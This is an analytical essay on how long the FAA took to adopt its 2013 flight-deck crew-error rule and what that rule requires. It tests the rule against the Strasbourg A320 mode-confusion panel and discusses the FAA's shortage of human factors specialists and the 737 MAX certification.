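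The FAA tried to speed up its rulemaking in 1998. It created a steering committee of senior managers, a manual with target times for each step, and a new system for tracking documents. Government Executive's *Fatal Flaw* (2002) described this as the latest of many reforms that the agency's regulatory system had thwarted. GAO found that in the three years after the reform, the median time from start to final rule rose by about eight months, while the number of significant rules that the FAA finished fell from 18 to 11. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, replied that simple arithmetic could not capture the difficulty of each rule. This is true of any single rule, but it doesn't explain why the agency as a whole got slower.

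The table compares GAO's medians, in months, with the times for the three cockpit rules. GAO counted from the formal start of each project. For the cockpit rules, the count starts once the advisory committee had finished its work, so it leaves out the years of drafting.

| Step | GAO median | Autopilot | Alerting | Crew error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to proposed rule | 20 | 28 | 62 | 80 |
| End of comment period to final rule | 15 | 18 | about 14 | 25 |

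Even on this generous count, all three rules took longer than the median to reach a proposal. The crew-error rule took more than five times the 450 days that the FAA's 1998 guidance allowed for that step. It should have been quicker than the rules in GAO's sample, since it did not count as significant and so faced less review outside the FAA. The FAA may have received the draft in 2004 but not formally opened a project until years later. In that case, the FAA lost most of the time before the rulemaking started, and the rulemaking itself may have gone at a fairly normal speed.

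One theory in administrative law attributes delays like these to the "ossification" of federal rulemaking. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that courts, Congress and the White House had each added requirements for analysis and review, and that agencies had responded by making fewer rules and relying more on informal guidance. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the theory on federal rules from 1950 to 1990 in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). They found mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem, and concluded that agencies could still issue many rules reasonably quickly.

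The crew-error rule supports the critics more than it supports McGarity. It avoided most of the burdens he described, including a full economic evaluation, and drew no opposition that might have led to a lawsuit, yet it was the slowest of the three. But his theory fits the FAA's reliance on issue papers and policy memoranda in the meantime, which may have made a rule seem less necessary.

A rule on crew error had no deadline from Congress and no single accident behind it, so it could easily have waited while the FAA worked on others. The FAA's list of top-priority rules grew from 35 in February 1998 to 49 in March 2001, which GAO considered too many. GAO also found that managers moved staff off projects already under way whenever there was a well-publicized accident, a safety recommendation or an order from Congress. In May 1996, a month before the FAA team reported, a ValuJet airliner crashed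 near Miami, and the FAA had to take up the transport of oxygen generators and fire safety in cargo compartments. At the start of fiscal year 2001 the agency was also reviewing 84 recommendations from its advisory committee. GAO's data stop four years before the working group finished, so they show how the agency worked but not what happened to this rule.

### The terrain warning rule

The FAA was able to act much faster, as it did on terrain warning systems. On December 20, 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. In March 2000, four years and three months later, the FAA issued a rule requiring airlines to install systems that compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and alert the crew if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The rule covered aircraft already in service as well as new ones.

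The comparison is useful because Cali was partly an automation accident. According to Learmount, one of the pilots typed what he thought was the code for a radio beacon on the approach. The flight management system used a different naming convention from the charts, so the code selected another beacon well off to one side. The autopilot turned toward that beacon, and the crew did not stop the turn. The FAA team cited the crash as a prime example of the problem it was studying. The accident therefore supported both a device that warns of high ground and better design of the systems that had misled the crew. The FAA required the warning device thirteen years before it had a general rule on the design of such systems.

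General slowness cannot account for this difference, since the same agency handled both in the same period. Nor can the low accident rate alone, which applied equally to both. The two rules differed in several other ways:

- Manufacturers already sold a terrain warning system, while methods for assessing crew error were still in dispute.
- The FAA could go through past crashes and ask whether the device would have sounded in time. It had no similar way to count the accidents that a better-designed cockpit would have prevented.
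- An inspector can easily check whether an aircraft has the device. Whether a design makes errors likely is a matter of judgment.

The comparison involves too many differences to show which mattered most. But the FAA team had expected a delay like this, writing in 1996 that economic pressure would hold back a safety improvement unless it was "obvious, immediate, quantifiable, or in reaction to an accident".

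The autopilot rule falls in between, at about ten years. It dealt with a specific hazard that had already caused a major crash, and the FAA was considering changes to the rule before the team reported. The terrain, autopilot and crew-error rules therefore came out in order of how specific the problem and remedy were, with the most specific first. The alerting rule fits this pattern less well. It had a fairly narrow subject and support from a joint safety team, but the FAA still took more than five years to propose it.

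### Costs, benefits and Europe's head start

The FAA team thought costs would get more attention than benefits because they are easier to measure. A manufacturer can price a redesign, but the accident rate is too crude to show a small improvement in training or design. The team saw this effect in changes to aircraft already in service. The manufacturer often paid for changes the FAA ordered, but the airline often had to pay for those the manufacturer only recommended, and it was unlikely to do so without a clear economic benefit or a serious accident.

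By 2013 there were fewer accidents left to prevent. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team reported that the US fatality rate for commercial flights had fallen 83% by 2007. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group warned that low accident rates made the cost-benefit case for further rules "very challenging".

The FAA's economic evaluation suggests that high costs and uncertain benefits did not hold up the crew-error rule. The agency found no additional costs and no additional safety benefits, because it expected manufacturers to follow the European rule whatever it did. It decided that the only remaining benefit, cooperation between the FAA and EASA, was enough to justify a rule with no added cost. Department policy let it skip a full evaluation because the expected cost was minimal.

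The FAA officially credited its rule on crew error with no safety benefit, which is rather odd because the same document described crew performance and error as significant factors in a majority of airliner accidents.

Two companies disputed the FAA's estimate that the rule would cost nothing. Cessna expected to pay for human factors specialists and for the more methodical process in the FAA's guidance. The FAA answered that Cessna would have to pay for these anyway to sell aircraft in Europe. Garmin pointed to the cost of changes to existing aircraft. The FAA replied that a change would cost more only if it was large enough for the new rule to apply and the company did not expect to seek European approval. It said it had already counted those costs when it issued its general rule on changed aircraft in 2000.

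This argument is consistent, but it depends on companies complying with the European rule, which Garmin doubted. If Garmin was right, both of the FAA's figures were too low, because the US rule would have imposed some costs and made some cockpits safer.

European adoption therefore made the US rule cheap. Before then, the FAA would probably have had to justify it the way it justified the rules on autopilots and alerts, by working out how many accidents or injuries the rule had to prevent to pay for itself. Those two rules passed. Once Europe acted, the crew error rule no longer needed that justification. If cost had been the main obstacle, a US proposal should have followed quickly, but it took at least another three years.

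Adoption in Europe also made the US rule less urgent. By the FAA's reasoning, American passengers were already getting the safety benefit, so another year of delay would do no harm and the staff could work on something else. The FAA did not say this in the final rule, but it follows from the evaluation.

Europe's head start on the crew-error rule seems to explain only part of the delay. The same office received the draft alerting rule at about the same time, and Europe had no head start on alerting, but that proposal still took 62 months, compared with 80 for crew error. If 62 months was the normal wait in that office, Europe's head start added about a year and a half. This estimate is rough, partly because the joint safety team was pushing for the alerting rule, which may have shortened its wait.

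### Resistance

The FAA team expected people to resist its recommendations and listed eight barriers. Some of them are well documented, while others remain predictions.

| Barrier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too few people and too little money and time | Strong. GAO found that the FAA had too many top-priority rules and kept moving staff between them. |
| Legal liability | Strong for data sharing, where legal worries stopped an exchange between airlines in 1996. None in the published notices on the three rules. |
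| Resistance to change | Some. Manufacturers objected to parts of the autopilot draft. |
| Protecting turf | Predicted only. |
| Defensiveness | Predicted only. |
| Blaming others | The team saw several cases during its study, but did not link them to any rule. |
| A belief that the FAA already interfered too much | The team heard this often, and the 2013 working group reported similar complaints. |
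| Misunderstandings about human factors | The team met many of them. Their effect on the rules is unclear. |

One misunderstanding was that anyone can do human factors work because everyone is human. Another was that an experienced pilot is a human factors expert. Some people also thought a specialist could fix the displays after engineers had finished the design. The team replied that clearer mode annunciations would not solve the problem if the modes were badly defined.

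Another argument was that manufacturers did not need to fix a design if airlines could "just train the pilots more". The FAA's 1996 team accepted that training was sometimes the only short-term answer, but wanted better designs to follow. In 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group again recommended training and procedures for the near term, and fewer, simpler modes with better feedback for the longer term. Training had remained the first response for seventeen years, partly because an airline can change a training course much faster than a manufacturer can replace a fleet. This does not show that anyone used training as a reason to block a rule.

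The 2013 group also criticized regulators, finding that standards for new technology were sometimes slow to appear and that officials were sometimes reluctant to change existing policies. The reasons it gave included risk aversion, slow document procedures, and a failure to understand why a policy existed. But it complained mainly about slow approvals and requirements that were no longer needed, which was closer to asking for less regulation than for faster safety rules. It relied on interviews and its members' own experience.

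There is little sign that industry resistance delayed the crew-error rule after 2004. Manufacturers that sold in Europe had to meet the requirement anyway. Cessna came closest to asking for a delay. In its comments on the proposal, it wanted the FAA to have "a well thought out approach to HF [human factors] issues" before adopting the rule to match Europe's. Cessna worried that it would have to wait for one of the FAA's few human factors specialists to approve its work. These comments came after the proposal was published, so they cannot explain why the proposal took so long to appear.

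### The case that the delay was reasonable

A bad rule can do harm, and the FAA team had seen an example. An airline wanted to use GPS for navigation and landing approaches, which people generally agreed would improve safety. The responsible FAA office applied an inflexible policy, and the airline dropped the project because it considered the resulting standards unjustified and too expensive. A vague rule on crew error could have caused many such disputes, because it would apply to nearly everything a pilot touches or reads. The team wanted any new rule to make clear what a manufacturer had to do and how it would know when it had finished.

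Careful study can also show that acting at once might have made things worse. GAO described how the FAA took seven years to act on a safety board recommendation to require child seats on aircraft. The agency had found that the requirement might lead some families to drive instead, and that more people could die as a result.

The FAA also had other ways to reduce risk. The 83% fall in the fatality rate came while the crew-error rule was still pending. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team credited the fall to its own program of safety improvements, which did not depend on that rule. If the same specialists could work on either that program or a rule Europe was already enforcing, the program may well have been the better use of their time.

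These arguments are stronger for the years before June 2004, when experts still had to decide what the rule should require, than for the years after. The FAA's requirements ended up matching EASA's, so the FAA did not use the later years to write a better rule. The delay after 2004 was reasonable only if the staff were doing more valuable work, and the FAA did not say in the final rule what they were working on instead.

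## What do the rules require, and would they catch a confusing mode design?

Section 25.1302, the crew-error rule that the FAA issued in 2013, requires a manufacturer to show that a trained crew can use the cockpit safely. The FAA decides whether the manufacturer has done so. The rule takes up less than a page and contains no measurements, no list of forbidden designs and no limit on how many mistakes crews may make. A good test of the rule is to apply it to a design that regulators once approved and that may later have contributed to a crash.

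### The Strasbourg control panel

On the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, pilots could set a descent in two modes. In one they chose a vertical speed, in feet per minute, and in the other a flight path angle, which is how steeply the aircraft descends relative to the horizontal. The control panel displayed the two in similar ways. The FAA team wrote in its 1996 report that some people believed this similarity had played a major role in the crash and in several similar incidents.

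Suppose that a pilot sets the digits 33, and that the panel leaves off the last two zeros of a vertical speed. The digits then mean 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet per minute in the other. The two are related by a simple formula:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(flight path angle)

At a ground speed of 150 knots, the aircraft covers about 15,190 feet of ground per minute. A descent angle of 3.3 degrees therefore gives a descent rate of 15,190 × 0.0577, or about 876 feet per minute.

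| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "33" | 3.3 degrees | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent | about 880 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Angle of descent | 3.3 degrees | about 12.3 degrees |
| Time to descend 3,000 feet | about 3 minutes 25 seconds | about 55 seconds |

A crew that wanted the first descent and got the second would be 1,000 feet too low after about 25 seconds.

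The A320's certifiers had accepted this resemblance because they believed the mode annunciations and the crew's monitoring would prevent confusion. The FAA team concluded that this belief seemed to have been wrong.

### What section 25.1302 requires

The rule covers equipment that pilots use to operate the aircraft from their normal seats. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, must show that a qualified crew trained on it can safely perform all the equipment's intended tasks. The FAA rule requires this for each item "individually and in combination" with the others. A new display that is clear by itself can therefore fail if its symbols conflict with those on the display next to it. The requirement also applies in emergencies.

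**Paragraph (a)** requires the controls and information the crew needs for these tasks. The applicant lists the tasks for each piece of equipment and shows that the crew has what it needs to perform them. The Strasbourg panel would probably pass, because pilots could use it to set either kind of descent.

**Paragraph (b)** requires controls and information to be clear, unambiguous and precise enough for the task. Crews must be able to reach and use them in a way that suits the task's urgency, frequency and duration. The equipment must also make crews aware of how their actions affect the aircraft when safety depends on that awareness.

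In AC 25.1302-1, the advisory circular that accompanies the rule, the FAA treats information as clear and unambiguous if crews can read it correctly and understand it in the context of their tasks. The digits 33 meet the first condition but arguably fail the second, because a pilot can read them correctly and still misunderstand them. The FAA also warns that too much precision makes a display harder to read, which is one argument for shortening 3,300 to 33.

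**Paragraph (c)** requires the equipment's behavior to be predictable and unambiguous, and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. It applies only to "operationally-relevant" behavior, meaning what the crew perceives of the system and has to deal with. Pilots should be able to tell what the system is doing and why, but they do not need to know the computer code. The FAA wants displays to show what the crew has entered, what the automation is doing now, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. These are close to the questions pilots told the 1996 team they kept asking.

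The circular also has an example that matches the Strasbourg panel: a vertical speed control that can set either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. It comes in a passage on controls for automated systems, where the FAA wants pilots to understand clearly what they are controlling.

Paragraph (c) covers the flight management system, which the autopilot rule does not cover, but excludes systems that run with little or no help from the crew, such as engine-control computers.

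**Paragraph (d)** accepts that good crews using good equipment will still make errors, and requires the equipment to help them manage those errors. The FAA lists four ways to do this:

- The crew can detect the error or recover from it.
- The effects of the error are obvious to the crew, and the aircraft can still fly and land safely.
- The design discourages the error, for example with a cover over a switch or a request for confirmation.
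- The system's own logic prevents the error from having dangerous effects.

The applicant may use one or more of these. A manufacturer defending the Strasbourg panel would probably choose the first and argue that the crew could detect a wrong mode by looking at the annunciations.

### Qualifiers and exclusions

The phrase "to the extent practicable" appears only in paragraph (d). The FAA uses it to take account of cost and of how crews work. Too many guards on an engine's shutdown controls, for example, could stop a crew from shutting it down quickly in an emergency. A manufacturer can therefore argue that a protection against error would be too expensive or would interfere with the crew's work. Paragraphs (b) and (c), which address unclear information and unpredictable behavior, have no such exception.

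Paragraph (d) is also limited to errors that can be "reasonably expected in service". These include errors crews have already made with similar equipment and errors a specialist could predict from what is known about human performance. The Strasbourg error now qualifies on both grounds, because the 1996 team knew of similar incidents and someone had pointed out the resemblance before the crash.

All four paragraphs assume a trained crew, and the FAA does not expect a design to make up for poor training or lack of experience. Cessna objected that pilots see the same equipment differently depending on what they flew before. The FAA replied in its final rule that it did not intend to address this kind of bias directly. This gap is significant because the 1996 team had worried about pilots carrying old habits into a new aircraft type.

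Training does not fully excuse a bad design. The FAA acknowledges in the circular that regulators used to accept features known to contribute to error because training or procedures were supposed to reduce the risk. It now considers that approach "often inappropriate".

Paragraph (d) excludes poor skill in flying by hand, malicious or reckless acts, and anything a pilot does under threat of violence. It does cover deliberate acts in good faith. The FAA's example is a crew that ignores a genuine alert because it thinks the alert is false. Cessna thought the rule should focus on reducing nuisance alerts instead. The FAA kept the example because a design that produces many nuisance alerts may lead crews to ignore a real one.

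The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to go further and promote designs that keep pilots involved in flying, so that they notice failures sooner. The FAA refused to require this for every system because it could add a lot of work. Manufacturers can therefore still design cockpits in which pilots mostly watch the automation, provided the pilots can understand what is happening and tell when to step in.

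### Modes and alerts in the other two rules

Section 25.1329 deals with autopilot modes more directly. Paragraph (i) requires the manufacturer to design the system to minimize crew errors and confusion about its behavior (FAA, 2022). The aircraft must indicate the current mode and any armed mode, which is one waiting to take over when a condition is met, as well as transitions between modes and reversions, in which the system drops back to another mode. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. Controls and indications must be arranged logically and consistently, and both pilots must be able to see the indications.

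Much of this was not new. The earlier autopilot rule already required an indication of the current mode in some circumstances, and the FAA's *Flight director systems* (2022) reproduces a similar 1977 requirement for flight directors. Requiring a mode indication would do little about the Strasbourg panel, because the certifiers were already relying on the annunciations. The duty to minimize confusion is more useful, since it lets an FAA specialist object to the panel even when the annunciation is correct. But the rule doesn't define how much confusion is acceptable.

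The FAA gives more detail in its circular on crew error. It says that modes should be simple, the current mode should always be displayed, and changes the crew did not command should be noticeable. It also advises against designs in which the action needed to engage a mode depends on which mode is already active.

Section 25.1322 covers alerts. According to the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), an alert must help the crew identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do, if anything. Crews must be able to notice and understand it even when several alerts occur together, and it must disappear when the condition ends. The rule ranks alerts by urgency:

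- A warning means that the crew must know and respond immediately.
- A caution means that the crew must know immediately but can respond later.
- An advisory is for less urgent conditions that the crew still needs to know about.

This would have been little help at Strasbourg. Vertical speed and flight path angle are both normal modes, and a pilot might intend to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The FAA notes that aircraft systems often cannot detect what the crew intended, so they cannot identify an action as a mistake. An alert on every fast descent would also conflict with a principle the FAA stated when it proposed the alerting rule, that an event should trigger an alert only if the crew needs to know about it. A terrain warning system could alert the crew, but only once the aircraft was getting close to the ground.

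### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The FAA describes a process that starts early in the design. The applicant lists the cockpit systems and features that crews will use, the purpose of each, and the tasks that go with it. A vague purpose such as "enhance situation awareness" is not enough, because it could describe many different displays.

The applicant then judges how closely each feature needs examining, based on its novelty, complexity and integration. Novelty includes new technology, new procedures, new ways of using familiar equipment and changes to the crew's responsibilities. Complexity means how much the crew has to deal with, such as the amount of information on a display. Integration is the extent to which a feature depends on or affects other systems. A feature that is new but simple will probably need less scrutiny than one that is new and complex.

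A new panel like the one at Strasbourg should get extra scrutiny under this process. The FAA lists a knob with several control modes as an example of complexity, and the panel's effects depend on the autopilot and on a separate display of the active mode. The applicant and the FAA would have to agree on how much extra scrutiny to apply.

Next, the applicant works out which rules apply to each feature and proposes how to show that the feature meets them. The circular describes five general methods, which the applicant can combine.

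| Method | What it involves | What it could show about the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | Comparison with a system the FAA has already approved | Whether crews have used a similar panel without trouble |
| Design description | Drawings, layouts or an explanation of the design philosophy | Where the digits and annunciations appear |
| Calculation or analysis | A systematic study without pilots using the equipment | How the two descents differ, and how long a crew has to notice |
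| Evaluation | Trials by the applicant, using anything from a mock-up to an aircraft | Whether pilots choose the wrong mode, and whether they notice |
| Test | Similar trials on equipment that matches the final design, with an FAA official present | The same, with stronger evidence that the result applies to the real cockpit |

A realistic simulator trial would be the most useful. Pilots could fly a busy approach with a late change of plan, and the applicant could record whether they set the wrong kind of descent and how long they took to correct it. The FAA says crews must be able to recover from an error "in a timely manner". In the example above, a crew that took 25 seconds to correct the error would be 1,000 feet too low by then.

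Defining what result would count as a failure is much harder. The FAA considers it impractical to limit how often errors may occur in these trials, and says that no validated method can reliably predict how likely crews are to make them. If pilots make no errors, the scenarios may have been too easy. Errors may mean that the design needs changing, but they may also result from the procedures, the training or an unrealistically hard scenario. These are all reasonable possibilities, and they give a manufacturer several ways to explain a bad result without changing the panel.

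The alerting rule often requires simpler evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), applicants typically show compliance by describing each warning, caution and advisory light, or its electronic equivalent. They may also have to demonstrate likely combinations of alerts.

The manufacturer produces most of this evidence, and the FAA judges whether it is good enough. For many other rules, the FAA lets approved engineers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, formally find that a design complies. Cessna and Garmin complained that the crew-error rule had no clear arrangement for this. The FAA replied that it would limit these engineers' authority, and might review their recommendations itself, until they and the agency had more experience with human factors findings.

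### Would the Strasbourg panel pass today?

The 2013 rule makes it easier for an FAA specialist to reject the panel. Before then, a specialist who objected that the panel encouraged mistakes had to rely on narrower rules or general ones about crew error. The specialist can now say that the digits are ambiguous under paragraph (b), that the result of setting them is hard to predict under paragraph (c), and that the circular describes almost this exact problem. The manufacturer must prove that the design complies.

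But the manufacturer could still make the argument that succeeded the first time. In the circular, the FAA says that ordinary indications in a pilot's main field of view may be enough to detect an error, and it mentions mode annunciations, altitude and heading. The rule assumes that crews know how to use these displays. It also requires the FAA to consider the panel together with the rest of the cockpit, so the manufacturer could say that the digits are ambiguous only if you ignore the annunciation that explains them.

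The difference is in the evidence needed to support this argument. The FAA warns that a description of the design may not be enough to show that crews will detect an error, and that trials with pilots may be necessary. The 1996 team also found that crews tended to notice unexpected automation behavior from the aircraft's movement before they saw it on the displays. A specialist who knew this would have good reason to insist on a simulator trial, in which pilots might well fail to notice the wrong mode in time.

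The rule would therefore probably catch the Strasbourg panel if the specialist insisted on a realistic trial and took the errors seriously, but it would not force the FAA to reject the panel. The circular is not binding, "may be necessary" is weaker than "must", and the people involved would still have to decide whether the annunciations were good enough, a judgment the original certifiers got wrong.

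The manufacturer of a later aircraft with the same panel could submit a statement of similarity, which saves it from repeating work on a design that has already proved safe. The FAA says there should be evidence that the older system does not contribute to crew errors, or that crews can manage the errors that occur. That would be hard to claim after the Strasbourg crash, but before it, a few years of uneventful flights could have made the panel look safe.

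### General rules and specific ones

Section 25.1302 is mainly a performance-based rule, meaning it sets a result and lets the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. A prescriptive rule would specify the design, for example by requiring a panel to show vertical speeds with all their digits and flight path angles with a decimal point and a degree sign. That requirement would have removed the resemblance between the two readings at Strasbourg, and an inspector could have checked it quickly.

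The best argument for performance-based rules is that regulators cannot foresee every confusing design. For example, older rules covered which way a control should move, but not cursors or on-screen menus. The 1977 alerting rule prescribed colored lights, and the FAA later acknowledged that newer systems combining sights, sounds and touch worked better.

Specific requirements can also create confusion when regulators add them one at a time. In 1996 the FAA team found that the agency had contributed to the clutter of cockpit warnings by requiring particular kinds of alert for particular hazards, whether or not they fitted the rest of the cockpit. A manufacturer could comply with each of these rules and still produce a cockpit that overwhelmed its crew. Separately, the team recommended that new rules on human performance describe acceptable processes and methods rather than set specific design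 requirements.

The best argument for prescriptive rules is that they depend less on who applies them. Cessna worried that officials would disagree about the crew-error rule, much as the FAA team had warned in 1996 that without objective standards, one person's opinion becomes the standard. This matters most when a design is nearly finished and a change would be expensive. A specialist who can cite a specific ban does not have to win an argument about whether pilots will notice an annunciation.

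A rule can also combine the two approaches. The autopilot rule requires manufacturers to minimize mode confusion, but it also does not allow a switch position to serve as the mode indication. That ban dates from the 1970s and still makes sense on a modern aircraft because it prevents a known mistake without dictating the rest of the design. The FAA could have written a similar ban on showing two different quantities in a way that pilots could confuse, which was the problem at Strasbourg. Instead, it addressed that problem in the circular, where a manufacturer can propose another way to comply.

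## Did the certification offices get human factors specialists?

The FAA hired several human factors specialists for its certification offices after 1996, but in 2013 it still had fewer than it needed. The shortage matters because the crew-error rule leaves so much to the judgment of FAA staff. A reviewer trained in human factors might insist on a realistic simulator trial of a confusing panel and know how to interpret the errors, while an untrained reviewer might accept a drawing that shows where the mode annunciations are.

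### What the 1996 team wanted

In recommendation Knowledge-10, the FAA team asked the agency to put human factors experts in its certification offices and in the offices that write its standards. They would belong to certification teams "in the same manner as other certification team members", such as the specialists in airframes or engines. The team suggested six duties for them:

- assess the manufacturer's plans for certifying the cockpit
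- take part in selected development work, to make sure that the design is adequate
- assess the manufacturer's reports of tests and analyses
- help write the certification requirements for cockpits
- take part in certification tests
- define criteria and measures of performance

The first two duties would bring specialists in early, when a design is still easy to change. The last duty is especially useful under a rule with no numerical limits, because someone has to decide before the trials begin what counts as a bad result.

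In 1996, test pilots did much of this work, but the team did not think their judgment could replace a systematic evaluation. Test pilots were more experienced than most airline pilots, and they tended to examine set cases of high workload, such as a flight on which one pilot is incapacitated. They did not always examine how two healthy pilots would share the work on an ordinary flight, so a design could be approved without anyone checking this. The FAA's other evaluation pilots, who advised on airline operations, were sometimes not qualified to fly the aircraft type they were assessing.

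A human factors specialist would instead observe a group of typical pilots using the equipment. *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, Mica Endsley's 2019 testimony to Congress for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study in which researchers recreated the conditions of an accident involving automation. Of the 12 pilots, 10 made the same error as the original crew. Twelve is a small sample, but a single test pilot who avoided the error, as the other two did, would have had little reason to object to the design.

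The FAA had already had a similar problem with air traffic control equipment. GAO's *Human Factors* (1996) reports that the agency asked users which designs they preferred instead of measuring how well people performed with each. Different groups preferred different designs, and the failure to follow human factors principles delayed some projects.

### How many specialists the FAA had

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already recommended in July 1988 that the FAA develop human factors expertise among its regulatory staff. Congress passed a law that year, but it dealt with research and required the FAA to do more of it and to coordinate with NASA and the Department of Defense.

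Most of the human factors specialists that GAO described in June 1996, nine days after the FAA team reported, worked in research. The FAA's Human Factors Division had seven, one of them part-time. The Office of Regulation and Certification, which approves aircraft designs, planned to hire "at least one". The office's head told GAO that the division's specialists did not have the expertise to help develop certification requirements. That may have been true, since research and assessing a manufacturer's design are different jobs, but it left the office dependent on people it had not yet hired.

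FAA managers also had no duty to consult a specialist. A 1993 order made them responsible for considering human factors in their work, but it set no minimum standard and did not say how to do it. Officials in the certification branch told GAO that they had not fully established procedures for considering human factors. The agency had a coordinating committee on human factors, but its chair described it mainly as a place to exchange information.

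The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that by 2013 the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service had hired several human factors specialists but had difficulty filling their positions when they left. The group did not say how many it had. The FAA's aviation safety organization had one chief scientific and technical adviser for human factors on the flight deck and another for maintenance. In Finding 20, the group concluded that regulators had become more knowledgeable about human performance, but that demand for this expertise exceeded the supply. It expected demand to keep growing.

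"Several" is better than a plan to hire at least one, but it doesn't show how many certification projects had a specialist. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group suggested that some had none. It wrote that members of certification teams were often pilots and engineers without human factors training, and that human factors expertise was not "necessarily part of these teams". The 1996 team had used the same words, and much of the passage on test pilots is also nearly identical in the two reports. The later group may have reused the text, especially as Kathy Abbott co-chaired both groups. But its members included FAA certification staff, who were in a good position to object if the description was badly out of date.

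The group did not explain why the FAA had trouble replacing people. One likely reason is the small size of the profession. The society for which Endsley testified is the largest of its kind, and in 2019 it had just over 4,600 members, who worked in aviation, health care, power, consumer products and many other fields. Manufacturers were also hiring more specialists, so the FAA may have been competing with the companies it regulated.

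The new rules increased the need for human factors specialists. The working group credited the rules on autopilots, alerts and crew error with drawing more attention to human factors during certification. The crew-error rule depended on expert judgment, and the FAA was struggling to keep enough experts when it finally adopted the rule. Cessna had raised this shortage in its comments on the proposal.

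### Training, a job aid and a reference guide

The FAA also tried to teach human factors to the staff it already had. The 1996 team had recommended a guide to the relevant rules and guidance (Knowledge-8) and initial and recurrent training (Knowledge-9). By 2013 the FAA was distributing a job aid for certification staff, according to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group. It had also held several workshops and produced an interactive video course on evaluating displays. But the training did not yet involve Flight Standards, the branch that oversees airlines and pilots, although the 1996 team had wanted that branch included too.

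The most substantial of these aids came from the Volpe Center, a research center within the Department of Transportation. The requirements and advice on cockpit displays and controls were scattered across many documents, some several hundred pages long with only a few pages on human factors. The FAA asked the center to collect this material in one reference. The Volpe Center's *Composing the Go-To Human Factors Guide for Flight Deck Enhancements* (2017) describes the reference, which covers ten topics, including automation and error management, and has sample checklists and test scenarios in its appendices. The center claimed that the reference had "major impacts" on the industry but gave no figures.

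A reference like this helps an engineer who does not know which requirements apply to a new display. It also helps a small manufacturer find problems before applying for approval. But as the Volpe Center pointed out, the document does not replace the FAA's rules or guidance, and following it does not prove that a design complies.

The FAA also had research to draw on. *Federal Aviation Administration Flight Deck Human Factors Research Program*, by Chappell, Bolinger and Awwad, described more than 50 projects on pilots, maintenance staff and aircraft systems. Scientists in universities, industry and other parts of government did much of this research, and FAA certification officials applied the findings when approving aircraft systems.

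None of this fully replaces a specialist on the certification team. When pilots make errors in a simulator trial, somebody still has to work out why and judge whether the manufacturer's explanation is convincing. Better training may increase the demand for specialists, because engineers who know more about human factors will notice more problems that they cannot settle themselves.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

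Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. Boeing had added an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

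Endsley explained that the crews struggled partly because their manuals and training did not mention MCAS and no display showed that it was moving the stabilizer. They also faced several alerts about airspeed and altitude, which did not identify the real problem. The design relied on pilots responding within three seconds. Endsley argued that this was unrealistic, since people have to notice an alert, interpret it and often look for confirmation before they act. She spoke for a professional society whose members would benefit if regulators employed more of them, but the accident reports and official reviews also described human factors problems.

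The FAA asked a panel of outside experts, NASA staff, foreign regulators and some of its own employees to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that some existing rules, policies and methods for dealing with human factors had been used only in part or not at all. It also found that some of the FAA's own rules and guidance were out of date, and singled out the guidance on how long pilots take to recognize a failure and react to it.

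The panel recommended that the FAA expand its human factors resources for certification. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), it also asked for a review of staffing at the office that oversaw Boeing, but this request concerned experienced engineers in general. Other news reports described a broader shortage at the FAA. Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing for 737 Max* (2019) reported that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to examine the design changes fully. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that it lacked the expertise to understand the automated system.

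The FAA lacked information as well as people. AIN reported that the agency knew too little about what MCAS did, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's certification plans properly. MCAS had started as a fairly mild system and become much more aggressive during development. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, asked whether poor communication had contributed to the failure to consider the consequences of this change.

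More specialists therefore might not have prevented the crashes. A specialist who studied the early version of MCAS and never heard about the later one could not have helped much. But testing the three-second assumption was the kind of work the 1996 team wanted specialists to do. The team also wanted specialists to take part in development, which would have given them a better chance of learning that the system had changed.

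### Delegation to manufacturers

The FAA delegates some findings of compliance through a program called Organization Designation Authorization. A company sets up a unit whose employees make these findings for the FAA but stay on the company's payroll. This saves the FAA from checking thousands of routine details, and the people in the unit usually know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency.

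Under delegation, the company's unit needs human factors expertise to make the findings, and the FAA needs it to decide which findings to delegate and to check the unit's work. Deciding what to delegate can be difficult because it may require recognizing from an early description that a system depends on a doubtful assumption about pilots. MCAS could look like a routine change to the flight controls to someone who did not ask what the crew would see and do when it went wrong.

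Employees in these units can also come under pressure from their employer. AIN reported that the review found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. Human factors findings may be especially vulnerable to such pressure because they often rest on an engineer's judgment, such as that a display will confuse pilots, rather than on a measurement, such as one showing that a part is too weak.

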